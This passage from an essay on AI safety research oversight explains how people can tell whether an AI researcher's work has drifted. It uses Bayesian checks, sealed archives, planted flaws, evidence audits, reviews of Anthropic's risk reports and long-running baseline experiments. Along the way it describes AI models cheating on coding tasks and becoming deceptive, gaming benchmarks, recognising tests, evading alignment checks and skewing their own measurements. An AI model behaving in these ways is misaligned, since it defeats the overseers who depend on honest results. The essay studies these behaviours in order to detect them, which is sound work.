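An AI researcher that never disagreed with the archive would be of little use, because good research is supposed to correct old results. A contradiction between a new finding and an archived one is therefore only weak evidence of drift, and people have to work out whether the research has drifted or improved.

### What one departure proves

Suppose an AI researcher produces 1,000 findings on questions that people answered before the handover, and 5% of them come from research that has drifted. Suppose also that drifted findings differ from the human answer 60% of the time, and sound findings differ 30% of the time because some human answers were wrong or are out of date. Then 30 of the 50 drifted findings differ from the human answer, and so do 285 of the 950 sound ones. Only 30 of these 315 findings, or 9.5%, come from drifted research, so anyone who treated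 every difference as drift would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

Now suppose people run a further check on those 315 findings, and half of the drifted ones fail it but only 5% of the sound ones do. About 15 drifted findings and 14 sound ones fail, so a finding that fails has a 51% chance of being drifted. The calculation is shorter in odds:

(1/19) × 2 × 10 = 20/19

The starting odds of drift are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A departure is twice as likely under drift as without it, so it doubles the odds. The failed check is ten times as likely under drift, so it multiplies the odds by ten.

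The factor of ten is correct only if the check adds new information. An AI reviewer that objects to whatever differs from the archive would object to all 315 findings, and the probability of drift would stay at 9.5%. Passing the check is less informative than failing it. A finding that differs from the archive but passes the check has a 5.2% chance of being drifted, about the same as before any checking, because the check misses half of all drift.

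These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. If the starting rate of drifted findings had been 20%, the same two signs would have raised the probability of drift to 33% and then 83%.

### Repeating and explaining a disputed result

A hypothetical dispute shows where a second sign could come from. In 2026, a human team trains a model on coding tasks that it can pass by cheating. Afterwards the model deceives users in 15% of trials, compared with 3% for a copy trained on tasks it couldn't pass by cheating. In 2030, an AI researcher reports that this kind of training doesn't make models more deceptive.

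People can first repeat the 2026 experiment on the archived model, with the old test and scoring code. If they get 15% and 3% again, the old result wasn't a fluke. They can then ask the AI researcher to run the same experiment on that model. If it reports 4% where they found 15%, it is measuring something differently, and its transcripts may show that it drops trials with unclear answers. If it also finds 15%, its measurements are probably sound, and the difference comes from the newer models or how developers train them.

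The next check is whether the new theory explains why the old result looked right. Physicists could explain Newton's success when relativity replaced his mechanics. For an object moving at speed v, relativity changes Newton's value for momentum by a fraction of about v²/2c², where c is the speed of light. For an airliner flying at 300 metres per second, that is 5 parts in 10 trillion, which is too small for ordinary measurements to detect.

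In the invented dispute, the AI researcher might point out that the 2026 instructions forbade cheating, so a model that cheated was also learning to break rules, whereas developers in 2030 tell the model that cheating is allowed in these exercises. That difference would account for both results. But a capable AI could probably devise a plausible explanation for any earlier result, so people shouldn't give this one much credit until they have tested what else it predicts.

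If the explanation is right, retraining the archived base model with cheating allowed should lower its deception rate from 15% to about 3%, and training a 2030 model with cheating forbidden should raise its rate. The AI researcher should write both predictions down before anyone runs the experiments. In 200 trials, the retrained archived model should give about 6 deceptive answers if the explanation is right, and about 30, with a standard deviation of 5, if the change in instructions made no difference. A count of 8 would strongly favour the explanation, and the departure would look like progress. A count of 29 would be a sign of drift, although sound researchers also make wrong predictions.

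Experiments can settle this dispute, but they can't settle whether a powerful new model would cause a catastrophe if it had the chance, so people depend more on checking the reasoning there.

### Tracing claims to evidence

A reviewer can also check whether the cited source, the code and the results support each claim in a research report. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for four AI systems that carry out whole research projects. It uses the term "claim drift" for an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the evidence the system gives. Unlike research drift, which can develop over years, claim drift happens within a single project.

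The mismatch can arise in three places:

- **From source to idea.** A system presents a finding that held only under narrow conditions as general support for its design.
- **From idea to code.** A system proposes an addition to an existing model but tests a replacement for that model, and then credits the result to the addition.
- **From experiment to conclusion.** A system credits an improvement to one component that it never tested separately.

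The definition of claim drift allows for progress. A system can change its method halfway through, as long as it updates the description and conclusion to match. In one project, the task was to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions. The first attempt replaced the model instead and did worse, and later versions restored it.

Wang and colleagues audited claims from projects on memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting and neural networks for physics problems. They report claim-drift rates of 3.6% to 16.7% for Xcientist, the system they built, and 10% to 100% for the other three, depending on the project and the type of mismatch. But these rates also include claims that the auditor couldn't verify within a fixed budget, and such claims account for most of the total. The team then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the unverifiable ones.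 The counts look quite different when separated:

| System | Claims checked | Mismatches at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches among these after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |

Over both rounds, the auditors found mismatches in 4 of 362 records from Xcientist (1%) and 48 of 344 from the three other systems (14%). A claim counts more than once if it needs more than one type of support.

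Even the 14% may be too high. People who reviewed 20 selected records changed six of the automated verdicts, all to "supported". In five cases they recovered records the automated audit had lacked. The comparison also favours Xcientist to an unknown degree, because its developers ran the audit and each system made different claims.

A missing record is weak evidence of drift. Of the 172 claims from the other systems that the auditors couldn't verify at first, the wider search found support for 113 and a mismatch for only 34. A confirmed mismatch is a good reason to distrust that finding, but ordinary carelessness may have caused it. To find out how strongly mismatches indicate drift, a laboratory could audit its frozen AI researcher in the same way. If the frozen model has mismatches in 4% of its claims and the new one in 14%, standards have probably fallen.

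Tracing claims back to the records won't expose a badly chosen question or a weak test. An AI could accurately report that a model passed an honesty test, and every record would match, even if the test was far too easy.

### Objections to relying on the archive

Human baselines contain errors that many people share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that whole fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones. An AI that corrects a shared error sets off a false alarm. The checks above can deal with that, because an AI with good reasons for departing from the archive should be able to give them. But if the AI has learned the error from human writing, it will agree with the archive and set off no alarm.

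Comparison with the archive can't expose an inherited error, but custodians can estimate how common such errors are. They could keep unpublished human findings that later proved wrong, along with the original data, and ask the AI to interpret the data. An AI that often repeats the original mistakes probably shares other human errors. Custodians should also rely less on baselines in subjects where people seldom discover their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where repeated testing corrects errors well, with psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

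Another objection is that an AI that knows the baseline can match it while drifting in other ways. Training that rewards agreement with archived results would have the same effect, even if the AI didn't intend to deceive anyone. Alignment benchmarks already have this problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught models to game the benchmarks.

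The usual way to check whether an AI researcher has learned the published answers is to keep part of the archive sealed. Suppose the AI agrees with people on 95% of 60 published items but only 70% of 60 sealed items of similar difficulty. The standard error of the 25-point gap is about 6.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The AI has probably learned the published answers, and the sealed score is a better guide to its other work. However, the sealed items can only reveal drift on the kinds of question they cover.

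The archive also has no answers to questions that nobody had asked when it was made. For example, a finding about a training method invented in 2029 can't contradict anything written in 2026. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to introduce new research paradigms and to build safety assessments from concepts that people don't recognise.

A new theory sometimes has consequences for old cases, which people can check. Relativity had to reproduce Newton's results at low speeds, and a general theory of deception from 2030 should correctly describe the archived models of 2026. People can also apply old standards to new questions, for example by asking whether an experiment had a proper control group. If neither check is possible, people need to answer a sample of the new questions themselves before they hand the rest to AI, and they can do this only while they still understand the questions.

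Even then, an AI could answer every archived question correctly and never investigate the one that matters most, and this objection seems to have no adequate reply. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions among the tasks that people supervise badly. An archive can show that AI researchers have stopped working on a topic, but not that they have overlooked one people never thought of.

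### When a test might miss the danger

If a check finds no problem, people need to know whether it would have detected one. This was the main issue in METR's review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four kinds of evidence that its models have no severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company: experience with earlier Claude models, experience with adversarially designed training, details of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. The argument from earlier models uses them as a baseline, so it is weaker if new models differ from them in ways that matter. Anthropic acknowledges that models may change suddenly with scale and may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, but this is hardly an independent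 check.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

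Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If an assessment that catches 90% of such models finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If the assessment catches only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. The developer would publish the same clean result in both cases. Without an estimate of how often the assessment catches misaligned models, readers can't tell how much the result should reassure them.

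The public evidence can also give a wrong impression of how good the methods are. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

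METR had expressed similar doubts in March about Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might have recognised the tests. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for several weeks without a major incident, and would have been less confident without those weeks. Public use is useful additional evidence because it doesn't depend on the same tests, but it would reveal much less about research drift, which can continue for years without causing an incident.

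Reviewers who agree that the risk is low can also disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anyone who sets a threshold for research drift should define it in advance, precisely enough that two people looking at the same evidence would agree on whether it has been crossed.

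### Planting flaws to test the reviewers

A laboratory can measure how many errors its alignment researchers catch in review by giving them a mix of sound reports and reports with deliberate flaws, without telling them which are which. The flaws might include a missing control, a test whose answers leaked to the model, or ten results that all repeat one observation. If reviewers miss fairly simple flaws, they will probably miss subtler ones. Researchers have proposed tests of this kind, but a good one is difficult to design, and no results from a full trial on AI-run alignment research appear to be available.

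Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted flaws, or 70%. With only 40 flaws, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. If the reviewers also reject 10% of the sound reports, they are seven times as likely to reject a flawed report as a sound one. The laboratory can then use this measured ratio instead of the invented factor of ten.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many genuine errors remain. Suppose the same reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and find 14 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 14/0.7 = 20 in total and the reviewers missed six. But the errors that survive an AI's training may be the ones people are bad at noticing. If reviewers catch only 35% of genuine errors, there were about 40 and they missed 26. Planted flaws should therefore include mistakes that AI researchers have really made and that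 people found only by accident. The laboratory must also keep the flawed reports out of its research records and training data after the test.

If reviewers read a fresh sample from the same pool of flawed reports every year, a falling catch rate would show that they have become less careful or more trusting. The laboratory could also give the reports to its frozen and current AI reviewers.

The same approach works for whole models. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman proposes that a "red team" with full knowledge of a developer's checks should build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. If the team succeeds, the checks are inadequate, but its failure would be only indirect evidence that they work, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. Bowman also cites a trial in which several independent methods, including an examination of the model's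 internal features, revealed facts about its alignment that ordinary testing didn't readily show. The conditions were fairly favourable, so the methods may do less well in practice.

### What to do after an alarm

People can act without proof of drift. If relying on a drifted finding would do five times as much damage as setting aside a sound one, they should set a finding aside once the chance of drift exceeds one in six, or about 17%. In the example at the start, a departure with a 9.5% chance of drift would call only for a further check. If the finding failed that check, the chance of drift would rise to 51%, and nobody should use the finding to justify releasing a model.

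The laboratory should then save the logs, prompts and checkpoints and look for the cause, because the remedy depends on it. If reviewers have become more lenient, they can judge the affected work again by the old standard. If the scoring code has changed, engineers can correct it and rerun the experiments. If the cause is the AI researcher's training, the laboratory will probably have to retrain it.

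Bowman's essay describes how a developer can respond to signs of misalignment. The developer reads the training logs and data, tests several checkpoints, and runs small experiments to identify roughly what went wrong. It then returns to a fine-tuning checkpoint from before the problem, changes whatever caused it, and retrains from there. Simply training the model not to show the symptom could hide the problem. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed this by adjusting the training. The method depends on intermediate checkpoints, so a developer that keeps only finished models might have to restart fine-tuning from the beginning.

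Repeating this cycle makes the checks less trustworthy, as Bowman acknowledges, because the developer may end up selecting a model that evades them. Suppose the checks catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject a good one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being misaligned if training produces misaligned models 10% of the time, but about a 47% chance if it produces them 90% of the time. Nine failures in a row suggest that the true rate is closer to 90%, so a pass on the tenth attempt deserves much less trust than a pass on the first, and less still if the developer has been adjusting the training to satisfy those particular checks.

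Bowman thinks a developer with many different, excellent checks could perhaps repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three might run into trouble after a few. It would be sensible to reserve at least one check for the final model. If attempts keep failing in the same way, Bowman advises changing plans and explaining publicly why alignment seems so hard. The developer might also have to slow down. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety after misalignment incidents in 2026.

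Retraining the AI researcher doesn't correct the research it has already done. If an alarm sounds in November 2029 and tests on old checkpoints show that the problem began in March, the laboratory has eight months of findings to recheck, starting with any that supported a decision to release a model. It also has to find out whether those findings influenced the training of other models. People should do as much of the rechecking as they can, with help from a checkpoint that predates March, because the current AI researcher would be reviewing its own work.

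## How long a baseline stays informative

An eight-month-old checkpoint is usually a fair reference for rechecking recent findings. After five years it may be a poor one, even if its files are intact and its software still runs, because the models, the research questions and the reviewers have all changed.

### Five ways a baseline loses value

- **Its questions stop mattering.** A 2026 test might measure whether a chatbot flatters its user. If most models in 2031 work with other models and rarely talk to people, the result will have little bearing on their safety.
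- **Its scores saturate.** When every current model solves nearly every item, the test no longer measures progress.
- **Its secrets leak.** A sealed finding can lose its value in a day if it gets into training data, and nobody may notice.
- **The systems it describes disappear.** Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 language models between July and early October. Providers withdrew three of them before October, so Parikh could never ask those models one of the study's three versions of the questions.
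- **Nobody can interpret it.** Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that "GPT-4" was the name of several versions that behaved differently. If a study gives only that name, later readers can't tell which system it tested.

Stored weights keep a system from disappearing, and good notes keep a record readable. A leaked or outdated question needs a replacement.

How quickly a record becomes outdated also depends on the kind of finding it contains. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) proposes a rough order but hasn't tested it. Accuracy scores, rankings and claims about what AI can't do are the most likely to become outdated after a major release. A product's refusals and costs can change whenever the provider changes it. Patterns of error sometimes persist after the score has improved. Findings about people, such as how far they trust an AI's advice,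 often last longer.

An archive's benchmark scores should become outdated fastest and its raw human work slowest. A reviewer's notes from 2026 on why an experiment was inadequate will remain evidence of how people judged experiments that year, as long as later readers can understand them. Reviewers' ratings probably fall in between, because the rated reports stay the same while reviewers' standards change.

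### How quickly old ratings lose weight

A simple model shows how moving standards reduce the value of old ratings. Imagine that reviewers gave 100 ratings to a set of human-written reports in 2026. A laboratory later wants to compare an AI's new reports with that set, so it needs to know how today's reviewers would rate the old reports. The old ratings are worth as much for this purpose as the following number of new ones:

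n / (1 + n·τ²·t/σ²)

- n is the number of old ratings, here 100.
- σ is the standard deviation of a single rating, here 2 points on a ten-point scale.
- t is the time since the ratings, in months.
- τ measures how fast the reviewers' standard moves, here 0.1 points per square-root month.

The unit of τ comes from the assumption that drift is a random walk. Each month the standard moves up or down by a random step with a standard deviation of τ. Some steps cancel out, so after t months the standard has typically moved by τ√t, which is 0.35 points after one year and 0.6 after three.

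The formula follows from adding two sources of error. The average of n ratings has a variance of σ²/n, and drift adds τ²t. An average of m new ratings would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting σ²/m equal to σ²/n + τ²t and solving for m gives the formula.

With these numbers, the 100 old ratings are worth 50 new ones after four months, 25 after one year and 10 after three. Collecting 10,000 ratings at the start would raise the one-year figure only to 33 and the three-year figure only to 11, because by then nearly all the uncertainty comes from drift.

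Repeating the measurement helps much more. If, a year later, the laboratory has its current reviewers rate the old reports another 100 times, it has the equivalent of 125 current ratings, and the ageing starts again from the new date. New ratings don't help, however, if the question itself is outdated.

This is an illustration, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of τ for judgments of research. In the Duke University study, the average rating of unchanged ideas rose by 0.44 points within a few weeks. The rise could have been chance, but if it was real, τ could be 0.3 or more, and after a year 100 ratings would be as informative as fewer than four new ones.

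Drift may also be steady rather than a random walk. The voters on Chatbot Arena, for example, became harsher month after month. A standard that moved by 0.1 points in the same direction every month would be off by 1.2 points after one year and 3.6 after three, far more than in the random walk. But a laboratory that had measured the trend could subtract it.

### How medicine discounts old control groups

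Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare patients on a new drug with patients from an earlier trial who didn't receive it. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set out conditions for using such historical controls. The earlier patients should have received the same standard treatment in a recent study with the same entry rules and the same way of measuring outcomes. They should be similar to the new patients, largely the same investigators should have run both studies, and there should be no other reason to expect a difference. Pocock treated any remaining difference between old and new controls as random, which leads to the same kind of discount as the formula above.

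A later method, the power prior, gives the old data a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.25, 100 old patients count as 25. Some versions lower the weight automatically if the old controls differ from a small group of new ones. An archive could similarly collect a few new human ratings each year and give the old ones less weight if the two sets differ. Pocock's conditions would be hard to meet in full, since an AI researcher in 2031 will probably study different models with different methods.

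### How soon conclusions go out of date

Medicine also has evidence on how long whole conclusions last. A systematic review combines the results of many studies of a treatment. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. They counted a review as needing an update if, for example, a main result gained or lost statistical significance, the size of an effect changed by at least half, or important new information about harm appeared.

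The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 23% needed an update within two years and 15% within one. For 7%, the new evidence had already appeared by the time of publication. This is partly because reviewers stop searching for studies well before they publish. Only 4% needed an update within a year of the end of the search. An archive should therefore date a baseline by when people collected the evidence, not by when they published it.

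These figures are close to what a constant risk would produce. If reviews went out of date at a steady rate with a median of 5.5 years, 12% would do so in the first year and 22% in the first two. Under a constant risk, an old review that is still valid is no more likely to go out of date next year than a new one, so a fixed expiry date would discard many sound reviews. A review's subject is a better guide than its age. Cardiovascular reviews went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others, and those with inconsistent original results at 2.15 times the rate. An archive could likewise recheck its contested findings more often than its settled ones.

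### Whether findings about old models hold for new ones

Nobody seems to have followed a large set of findings about AI models in the same way. Researchers have mostly measured how old the models are when a study appears. In the 40 studies that Iacono picked by hand, the newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days. Only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

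Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined a much larger set of papers. Across 12,668 of them, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Most papers didn't give a test date, so many of the dates are estimates. Among the 746 scored papers that did give one, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

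The most careful studies can end up testing the most outdated models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that randomised controlled trials tested models 2.81 generations behind the newest, compared with 1.73 for preprints. A large human baseline may have the same problem because it takes a long time to collect. Participants might finish studying a 2026 model after other researchers have moved on to its successors.

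Models also stay in use for less time. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked how many papers used each of 62 models as a research tool, and defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan. Use peaked 4.0 years after release for models from 2019, but after 1.5 years for those from 2023. These figures measure popularity, and an unpopular model can still be a good reference. But by the time a model becomes useful as an old baseline, few people may have recent experience with it. An archivist should ask researchers about a model's quirks within a year or two of its release.

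None of this shows that the old findings are wrong. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." To find out whether a finding still holds, someone has to repeat the study on other models.

Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026), in *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, repeated a study of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In the original study, GPT-4 caught most of the security flaws but also raised many false alarms. With the same prompts and the same 142 contracts, GPT-4 showed the same pattern again, and Google's Gemma-3 behaved similarly. But two other models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7, raised fewer false alarms and missed many more flaws. The original finding was reproducible, but it didn't apply to language models in general. The models differed in size, training data and design,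 so the replication can't show which of these caused the change.

In Parikh's study of 106 models, one finding reversed in newer models and another held. The study asked models about choices between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat, using either a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") or one that asked for confirmation ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 percentage points more often when the user added "right?", while the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Among Claude models, the effect went from 7 points more agreement with Claude 3 Haiku to 39 points less with Sonnet 5.5. Five of the six model families moved from no effect or more agreement to less agreement, although most of the effects in the oldest models were too small to be statistically significant.

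By contrast, 103 of the 106 models agreed more often when the user sounded unsure ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?") than when the user said "right?". This held for old and new models alike.

The reversal also depended on the exact wording. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", using "right?" instead reduced agreement in both old and new models. A later reader who knew only that a 2023 model "agreed more with leading questions" couldn't tell whether a 2031 result contradicted that finding.

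How well a finding carries over to newer models can also depend on the situation tested. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) put about 60 models through scenes in which a user pushes back. Behavior differed mainly between older and newer models in one set of scenes and between developers in another, though the second result rested mostly on a single scene. Results from older models would therefore have been a poor guide to newer ones in the first set, even if they had stayed accurate in the second.

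Findings about training methods may also fail to carry over, since one method from the April study of automated researchers showed no clear benefit on Claude Sonnet 4.

Parikh also describes how a fixed test can become misleading without anyone noticing. If developers train models to resist questions that end in "right?", the models will do well on the old test but may still give in to a hesitant user. Parikh recommends using new phrasings for each release and keeping the design the same. However, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reruns the same public questions on every release, for a few dollars per model or less. At that price, a laboratory can run both the old and new phrasings. If a model improves only on the old ones, its developer has probably trained it on something like the old test.

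### A list of open problems that aged in months

An archive might also include a list of questions that nobody could answer in 2026, to see which ones AI researchers later solve. Such a list can go out of date quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, and people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. These included the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with internal Claude models.

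*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that one OpenAI release on October 6 included proofs of 90 (18%) of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as most important. If each release solved 18% of the remaining problems, four releases would solve more than half of the list. Later releases could solve a smaller share because the hardest problems remain, or a larger share as AI improves.

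A list of open problems can be out of date from the start. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Anyone using the list to measure progress would have counted old solutions as new ones.

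A list of open alignment problems might age more slowly. But people have to judge whether a fuzzy problem, such as how to tell whether a model is scheming, has been solved, because a computer can't check the solution as it can a mathematical proof. Reviewers whose standards have slipped may therefore cross off problems that are still open. To guard against this, the archive should include criteria, written in advance, for what would count as a solution to each problem.

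### How biologists kept a frozen ancestor useful

A biology experiment has dealt with an ageing reference for more than 30 years. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a common ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows back through about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can revive later. To measure how much the bacteria have improved, they grow descendants and the ancestor in the same flask and compare how often each doubles:

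fitness = ln(A_f/A_i) / ln(B_f/B_i)

A_i and A_f are the numbers of descendants at the start and end, and B_i and B_f are the corresponding numbers for the ancestor. The researchers spread a sample on a plate and count the colonies, which are red for one competitor and white for the other.

Comparing an evolved population with its ancestor gets harder as the fitness gap widens, because the count of the ancestor becomes too small to be reliable. After 50,000 generations, fitness was about 1.7 times the ancestor's. If both competitors start in equal numbers, the ancestor then makes up about 11% of the flask after one day, 1.7% after two and 0.3% after three. A plate with 300 colonies would have about 32 from the ancestor after one day, five after two and probably one or none after three.

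Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, tested whether it would help to replace the ancestor with an intermediate reference, a strain from generation 5,000. They also grew this strain against the ancestor and used the result to convert their measurements to the original scale. They compared both methods with a third, which started with more of the ancestor, and all three gave practically the same estimates across 480 competitions. The intermediate reference was no more precise than the ancestor. They preferred to keep the ancestor for gaps of this size, but thought an intermediate reference might be better for larger ones.

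The team did switch to a reference strain from generation 40,000 for a different question. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) wanted to know whether the bacteria were still improving between generations 40,000 and 60,000, when the changes were small. Because the competitors were closely matched, each competition could run for three days, which made small differences easier to measure. After more than 1,100 competitions, they found an average fitness gain of 5.1%. A model in which fitness approaches an upper limit had predicted 1.3%, and one with no limit had predicted 3.9%.

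To connect this result to the ancestor, Lenski and colleagues had to assume that fitness is transitive. If the new reference is 1.65 times as fit as the ancestor, and a descendant is 1.03 times as fit as the new reference, then the descendant should be 1.65 × 1.03 ≈ 1.70 times as fit as the ancestor. They checked this by predicting each population's fitness from the older competitions with the ancestor. Across nine populations, the predictions and the new measurements correlated at 0.82, and the measurements weren't consistently higher or lower than predicted. This supports the assumption, although nine populations are too few to rule out small errors.

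Changing the reference didn't help with the other three populations. They had stopped forming colonies that researchers could count reliably, or had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the medium, so the standard test no longer worked. An AI that does research could also start working in ways the archived tests can't score, and a newer reference wouldn't solve that.

The team still used the ancestor in later work. *Idiosyncratic Fitness Costs of Ampicillin-Resistant Mutants Derived from a Long-Term Experiment* used a marked copy of it and strains from generation 40,000 as references.

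Even this well-documented record is easy to misread. *The stagnation paradox* criticises the claim, in a 2021 version of the experiment's Wikipedia article, that the bacteria grew about 70% faster than the ancestor after 20,000 generations. The critic objects that fitness describes two strains competing in one flask, and that the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. But producing fewer cells doesn't mean growing more slowly, and the evolved cells are larger. Wiser and Lenski report that faster growth in separate flasks explained much of the early gain in fitness. If specialists can misunderstand a fitness value while the original team is still available, an archived alignment score needs a definition, the raw data and a worked example. Raw data also allow new analyses, as when *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* reanalysed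 the old competitions with a different measure of fitness.

### Replacing a baseline before it fails

A laboratory can renew its archive by adding a new reference while the old one still works and measuring both at the same time. Each reference would include frozen models, human-written reports for reviewers to rate, and sealed findings. With a new one every two years, the schedule might look like this:

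| Year | Full measurement | Smaller check |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A | none |
| 2028 | A and B | none |
| 2030 | B and C | A |
| 2032 | C and D | A and B |

In 2028, the same reviewers would rate the reports in A and B together, and the laboratory would run the frozen models from both on the same tasks with the same harness. The difference between the results would link the two references. The smaller checks allow a comparison with the original that doesn't depend on the links in between.

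Two years is a placeholder. The bacterial experiment suggests keeping an old reference for as long as it works, since a replacement may add no precision and each added link in the chain of comparisons adds some error. But the bacteria became only about 1.7 times as fit in 50,000 generations, whereas an AI system doing research may go from failing almost every task of some kind to solving almost all of them between two releases. A laboratory then needs an intermediate reference much sooner. A list of open problems may need replacing every few months, while raw human work could last for many years.

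The laboratory should write its retirement rules before it sees any results. Otherwise it could drop whichever baselines show a decline, and the remaining ones would look reassuring. The rules might be:

- When drift has reduced 100 old ratings to the value of 25, have reviewers rate the same reports again. In the example above, this would happen once a year.
- When all current models solve an item in two successive releases, stop using it to measure progress but keep it to detect a decline.
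- When an item leaks, stop using it on models whose training data could include it.
- When no current decision depends on a question, stop running it routinely.
- Once a year, ask somebody outside the original team to recalculate an archived result from the notes. If that person can't, correct the notes while the team still remembers the work.

A retired item should stay in storage. It costs little to keep, and later researchers may find a use for it that nobody expected.

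### How errors add up along the chain

Each link between two references has some error. If every link has a standard error of s and the errors are independent, a chain of k links has a standard error of s√k. On a 100-point scale, five links with a standard error of 2 points each give the chain a standard error of about 4.5 points.

A direct comparison with the original may also be imprecise because the gap is so wide. If its standard error were 4 points, averaging it with the chained estimate and giving more weight to the more precise one would reduce the standard error to about 3 points. The difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of 6 points, so a difference of more than about 12 points would suggest that a link is faulty or that the references aren't transitive.

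Bias grows faster than random error because biases in the same direction don't cancel. If every link makes the newer reference look one point better than it is, five links add five points. The bias would be hard to notice in a single link because one point is well within the link's standard error.

### When AI helps to make the new links

AI graders could rate thousands of reports, which would make each link much more precise. With a standard error of 0.5 points per link, five links would have a total standard error of 1.1 points. But if the graders favoured the newer reference by one point in every link, the estimate would be off by five points and its standard error would still be 1.1.

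If a grader overrates both references by the same amount, the error cancels when the laboratory takes the difference. The difference is biased if the grader overrates the newer reference more, perhaps because AI helped to write its reports in a style the grader recognises. Successive graders from the same line of models could all share this bias, and the chain would then contain the drift that the archive is supposed to reveal.

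People can look for this bias by comparing the oldest and newest references directly. If each pair contains one report from each reference, and the difference between people's ratings of the two reports has a standard deviation of 20 points, about 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the five-point error. Detecting the one-point error in a single link would take more than 3,000 pairs, even if the AI's estimate had no random error. One large comparison across the whole chain is therefore a better use of human time than a small check of every link. At two hours per report and $150 an hour, 200 pairs would cost $120,000.

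People should choose the topics for each new reference before they consult an AI. If the AIs doing the research have stopped studying a question and also choose the topics, the reference will omit that question, and rating the reports more accurately wouldn't reveal the gap. AI can safely do more of the work that people can check, such as running the frozen models or searching for duplicate items.

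These checks depend on people who can judge the newest reports without AI. In fields where nobody can do that any more, the laboratory should mark the last reference that people judged themselves and report every later link separately, as a measure of agreement between AI systems.
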